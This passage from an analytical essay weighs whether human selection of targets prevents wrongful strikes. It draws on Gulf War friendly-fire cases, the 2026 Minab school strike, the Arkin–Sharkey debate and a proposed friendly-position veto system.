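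The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and the states will then decide whether it is binding. Magnus Løvold, a commentator who favours a treaty, described how the wording was weakened in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). At about 2 a.m. on the last night, the draft was still a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The agreed phrase, "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", does not commit states to any particular standard of human control.

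Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. According to Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms, Russia argued that existing law covered the subject, and most governments thought that law had not been written for automated targeting. They disagreed about which rules to have, and none of the reported positions depended on the idea that a weapon hits the right target whenever a person selects it.

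### Is human judgement necessary?

The Warrior strike is not evidence against the ICRC's position that human judgement is necessary, although people could easily use it that way. A person selected the target and the attack still went wrong, but refuting the ICRC's position would require showing that a weapon can attack lawfully and reliably without human judgement.

The claim is probably false if "human judgement" means that a person must pick each object. Ships have long had automatic guns that engage incoming missiles, and a fast object flying straight at a warship is usually a missile. The US directive exempts such defensive weapons from senior review if an operator supervises them and they attack only objects, not people. The claim is much more plausible if it means that people must decide where, when and against what kind of object a weapon may operate, because a seeker cannot establish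 whether friendly jets are also due back at the ship.

The 1991 strikes suggest that the person approving a target needs to know where it is. On 26 February, the pilots judged the vehicles by their shape and markings, but asking where the vehicles were would have saved the Fusiliers. A rule can require a person to approve a target without ensuring that they know its location.

### Does it make mistakes less likely?

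Two strikes cannot settle this claim. Settling it would require the error rates of people and of machines choosing targets in similar conditions. The Gulf War totals provide neither rate, and the HARMs that homed in on American radars flew in conditions too different for a comparison.

A human check is likely to help sometimes. The American gunner who noticed hot wheels on his thermal sight stopped an attack that everyone around him had reason to make. But the benefit depends on whether the person has information that the rest of the system lacks.

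To use invented numbers, suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and ten are wrong. A reviewer with separate information, such as a recent photograph or a call to the unit on the ground, might catch nine of the ten. A reviewer who works from the same map and intelligence as the software might catch only one, even though a person selects the target in both cases. A second reviewer who uses the same map would not help much, as was the case with the two pilots over C Company and the two commanders in the Apache strike.

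How thoroughly a reviewer can check a target also depends on the time available. In an hour, the reviewer can call the unit on the ground, but twenty seconds leaves time for little but another look at the picture.

### Does it leave somebody answerable?

The ICRC argues that people, not machines, remain legally responsible for the use of force. Human selection makes it easier to find the person who made the decision, but after the Warrior strike the pilots still did not answer the families' questions.

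Red Two is a harder case. If the missile malfunctioned, the pilot had chosen correctly and was not at fault, so knowing who selected the target does not show who was to blame. The court barred the families from suing the manufacturer.

Autonomous weapons also involve human decisions. Someone activates the weapon, and the US directive requires senior officials to approve it, which might leave a better record than a radio conversation. But none of these people would have chosen the particular vehicle or person that the weapon hit. An official who approved a weapon three years earlier can reasonably claim not to have foreseen one mistake, and so can the designer and the commander. Human Rights Watch has warned about this kind of accountability gap. The gap is a fair argument for human selection, but it concerns what happens after a mistake, and holding someone accountable afterwards would not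 have saved the soldiers in callsign 22.

Some objections to autonomous weapons do not depend on accuracy. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* identifies human agency, human dignity and moral responsibility as the core concerns, and considers them most acute for weapons that target people directly. Someone who thinks it degrading for a machine to decide to kill a person would object even if the machine never made a mistake, so the Maverick strikes are not evidence for or against that view.

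### Friendly soldiers and civilians

Much of the debate about human control concerns distinction, the rule that attacks may be directed only at combatants and military objectives. Neither Maverick strike broke that rule in the ordinary sense, because the pilots were trying to attack enemy soldiers in armoured vehicles and mistakenly killed friendly soldiers in armoured vehicles. The rule exists mainly to protect civilians, while friendly troops rely on their own side's procedures to prevent such mistakes.

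The Fusiliers had marked their vehicles with orange panels, their headquarters knew where they were, and the pilots badly wanted to avoid hitting them. Human selection still failed to protect them. One could argue that it would fail more often for civilians, who carry no such panels and whose movements no headquarters tracks.

Friendly troops can also radio for help, as they did in 2003, when a message stopped the A-10s before they made a third pass over the Blues and Royals. A family in a car has no radio on the pilots' frequency and no liaison officer who will recognise their grid reference.

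Errors against civilians are also easier to miss. An army notices the deaths of nine allied soldiers in one afternoon, but if the two vehicles had belonged to civilians, the pilots would have reported two destroyed tanks, and quite possibly nobody would have corrected them. Known mistakes may therefore understate the risk to civilians more than the risk of friendly fire.

There are serious objections to the argument, though. A bus looks much less like a T-55 than a Warrior does, so the particular confusion of 26 February would be less likely. (Civilians and fighters who drive the same pickup trucks are another matter, and they may be harder to tell apart than any two armoured vehicles.)

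The rules also differ for civilians. Additional Protocol I of 1977, the main modern treaty on the conduct of attacks, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. When in doubt, they must presume that a person is a civilian and that a school or house is not in military use. They must also weigh expected civilian harm against the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though it accepts many of the same obligations. The A-10 pilots believed there were no friendly forces in the area, so they lacked the reason to hesitate that pilots have when they expect civilians nearby.

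Planners can also list many civilian sites in advance. A hospital does not drive 27 kilometres in an afternoon.

Because of these differences, the number of Mavericks that hit friendly vehicles cannot be used to estimate how often pilots will hit civilians, or even which rate should be higher. But the friendly-fire cases still show that human selection does not guarantee civilians' safety. A pilot can misidentify a building for the same reasons he can misidentify a vehicle: a bad briefing, a wrong position, or a reassurance that applies to somewhere else.

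In proposals to the UN experts in August 2026, the ICRC (2026) also warned that autonomous weapons aimed at people could endanger wounded, sick or surrendering combatants. A list of friendly positions would not protect them, because they may wear enemy uniform and stand among enemy vehicles. A person or system would have to recognise that they have stopped fighting.

### The school at Minab

People on both sides of this question now cite a case from the US–Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), US forces used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon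 had not released its findings by 26 November.

Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

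Until the findings come out, Minab is poor evidence about whether people or machines choose targets better. If the officials are right that the intelligence was outdated, a person could have checked the target carefully and still approved it, because everyone was wrong about what the place was. That would resemble the Warrior strike. If people approved targets too quickly to check them, the pace would be part of the cause. At 1,000 targets in 24 hours, the force struck one about every 86 seconds on average, but that does not show how long anyone spent on each, because many people would have worked in parallel and could have prepared targets beforehand.

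### Arkin's case for machines

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known case that machines could do better. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argued that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do, though not perfectly. He considered human soldiers' conduct a low bar.

He gave several reasons. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can wait for more certainty before it fires. It can carry sensors that people lack and quickly combine information from many sources. It does not feel fear or anger. It also need not suffer from what Arkin called "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress ignore or distort new information that contradicts their beliefs.

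The 26 February attack illustrates that last point. The pilots expected Iraqi tanks and, even after a second look, mistook the vehicles for them. The pilots who saw orange panels in 2003 and decided they were rockets are an even better example. In both cases, the pilots might have doubted their identification if software had compared the vehicles with stored images of Warriors and other British vehicles, without using the briefing.

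The most direct reply came from Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield. In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), he argued that robots lacked the sensing to tell combatants from civilians. He also argued that nobody could give them an adequate definition of a civilian, since the law essentially defines one as someone who is not a combatant. Finally, he thought robots lacked the common sense to interpret what people were doing, whereas a soldier may realise that a man with a rifle is guarding sheep.

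Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so Sharkey's argument about sensing is now much weaker for vehicles. A modern system trained on suitable images should be able to tell a Warrior from a T-55 in a clear picture. His argument about interpretation has weakened less, because whether someone is surrendering depends on behaviour and context, and an opponent has a strong incentive to fake the signs.

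A machine that recognizes vehicles very well could still attack friendly ones. Suppose it identifies each Warrior correctly 99% of the time, and someone sends it to C Company's position, where there were about 37 vehicles, with orders to attack any tanks it finds. If its errors are independent, the chance that it mistakes at least one vehicle for a tank is 1 − 0.99³⁷, or about 31%. If the errors all have the same cause, such as low sun or an unusual angle, the chance could be nearer 1%, but the machine might then misidentify the whole company at once. The pilots left after firing two missiles, but a machine with more ammunition might have kept firing.

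The comparison also changes if the machine receives the same briefing as the pilots. Designers who want accurate results would normally let the software use location, because a tracked vehicle deep in enemy territory usually is an enemy. If the software's input then included the report that no friendly forces were within ten kilometres, it would make the same inference as the pilots, perhaps more consistently. Replacing the pilots would remove the part of scenario fulfilment that is a human weakness, but not the part that results from reasoning from a false premise.

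Evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not settle the question. The Navy's investigation of USS *Gettysburg*, released in December 2025, supports Arkin's view of people, because the crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed and acted on that belief. It also supports his critics, because the identification equipment had failed without the crew on watch noticing, and a machine relying on that equipment would have lacked the same information.

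In its advocacy paper, the ICRC disputes the claim that new weapons will be more precise and humane, arguing that the most technologically sophisticated recent wars have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" instead of better outcomes for civilians. This is a reasonable reply to people promoting these weapons, but it is a weak test of Arkin's claim, because the destruction in a war depends on what commanders decide to attack and how much harm they accept, and people still chose many of the targets in those wars.

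A joint appeal by the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC in August 2026 warned that the risks had intensified. According to Al-Monitor (2026), Laurent Gisel of the ICRC said that forces already use autonomous weapons, and in a wider range of environments, which raises the risk of civilian deaths. This is probably true if the weapons move from the open sea, for example, to places where people live. But that added risk comes from where forces use the weapons, and a person choosing targets would also make more mistakes in a town than at sea.

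A better test would show pilots and software the same pictures of Warriors and T-55s, taken from the heights at which the A-10s flew, and give both a briefing, sometimes false, that no friendly troops were near. Counting how often each flagged a vehicle as friendly despite a false briefing would show whether the software was less easily misled than the pilots.

Arkin favoured a moratorium on fielding such machines until researchers could show that they performed better than people, and he expected them to work alongside soldiers in narrow tasks. Some critics accept that machines could one day comply with the law better than people but doubt that governments will pay for the controls this needs. This disagreement is more about institutions than engineering, and the weakening of the text in Geneva gives the critics some support.

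### A machine that can only refuse

A machine could leave the choice of target to the pilot but block the launch if the target is too close to a known friendly position. People in the debate usually overlook this option and assume that a machine either chooses the target or stays out of the decision. Arkin's robot design included a similar check, an "ethical governor" that would stop any attack that broke its rules, though his robot could also choose targets.

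A veto based on positions is much easier to build than a machine that chooses targets. It compares the target's coordinates with an up-to-date list of friendly units, as the assistant DALO did in his head when the A-10 leader gave him the grid reference, so it does not have to recognise a Warrior. It also would not count as an autonomous weapon under the US directive, because it never selects or engages anything.

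| Case | Machine that blocks attacks near friendly positions | Machine that chooses targets |
|---|---|---|
| Warrior strike | Would have blocked it, given C Company's position | Would have had to tell a Warrior from a T-55 |
| Red Two, if the pilot locked onto it | Would have blocked it, given accurate positions for Red Two and the target | Might also have been drawn to the flare |
| Red Two, if the missile malfunctioned | No help after launch, unless the missile carried the check itself | No help if the same tracker guided the missile |
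| A school or hospital | No help without a current list of such sites | Would have had to recognise what the building was for |

The difficulty is deciding how large the blocked circle should be. Its radius must be at least the distance a unit could have moved since it last reported. For vehicles travelling at 30 kilometres an hour with reports three minutes old, the radius is 1.5 kilometres and the circle covers about 7 square kilometres. If the reports are ten minutes old, the radius is 5 kilometres and the area is about 79 square kilometres. Either circle would have stopped the pilots over C Company, whose position was in the middle of it.

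Either circle would also have stopped the A-10s from attacking a tank 1,000 metres from Pollard's company, which was outgunned and needed help. Troops in that situation would rightly want a way to override the machine. But an override returns the decision to a controller and a pilot who may be talking about different places. The veto is therefore most useful when pilots think they are far from friendly troops, and less useful in close support, where everyone already knows the danger.

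A machine that can only veto attacks makes different kinds of mistakes from one that chooses targets. If it blocks a good attack, an enemy tank survives for a few more minutes, which can cost lives but usually leaves time to correct the mistake. If it fails to block a bad attack, the force is in principle no worse off than it would have been without the machine. A machine that chooses targets badly kills people whom nobody would otherwise have attacked.

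A silent veto could still make things worse in practice. Pilots who know that the system blocks attacks on friendly troops may assume there are none when it allows an attack, and check less carefully themselves. If a unit is missing from the list, because its transmitter has broken or an ally uses a different network, the system's failure to block an attack is as misleading as the assurance about ten kilometres was on 26 February. The display would have to show pilots which friendly units were on the list and how old each position was, so that they did not assume an area was clear just because no listed unit was there.
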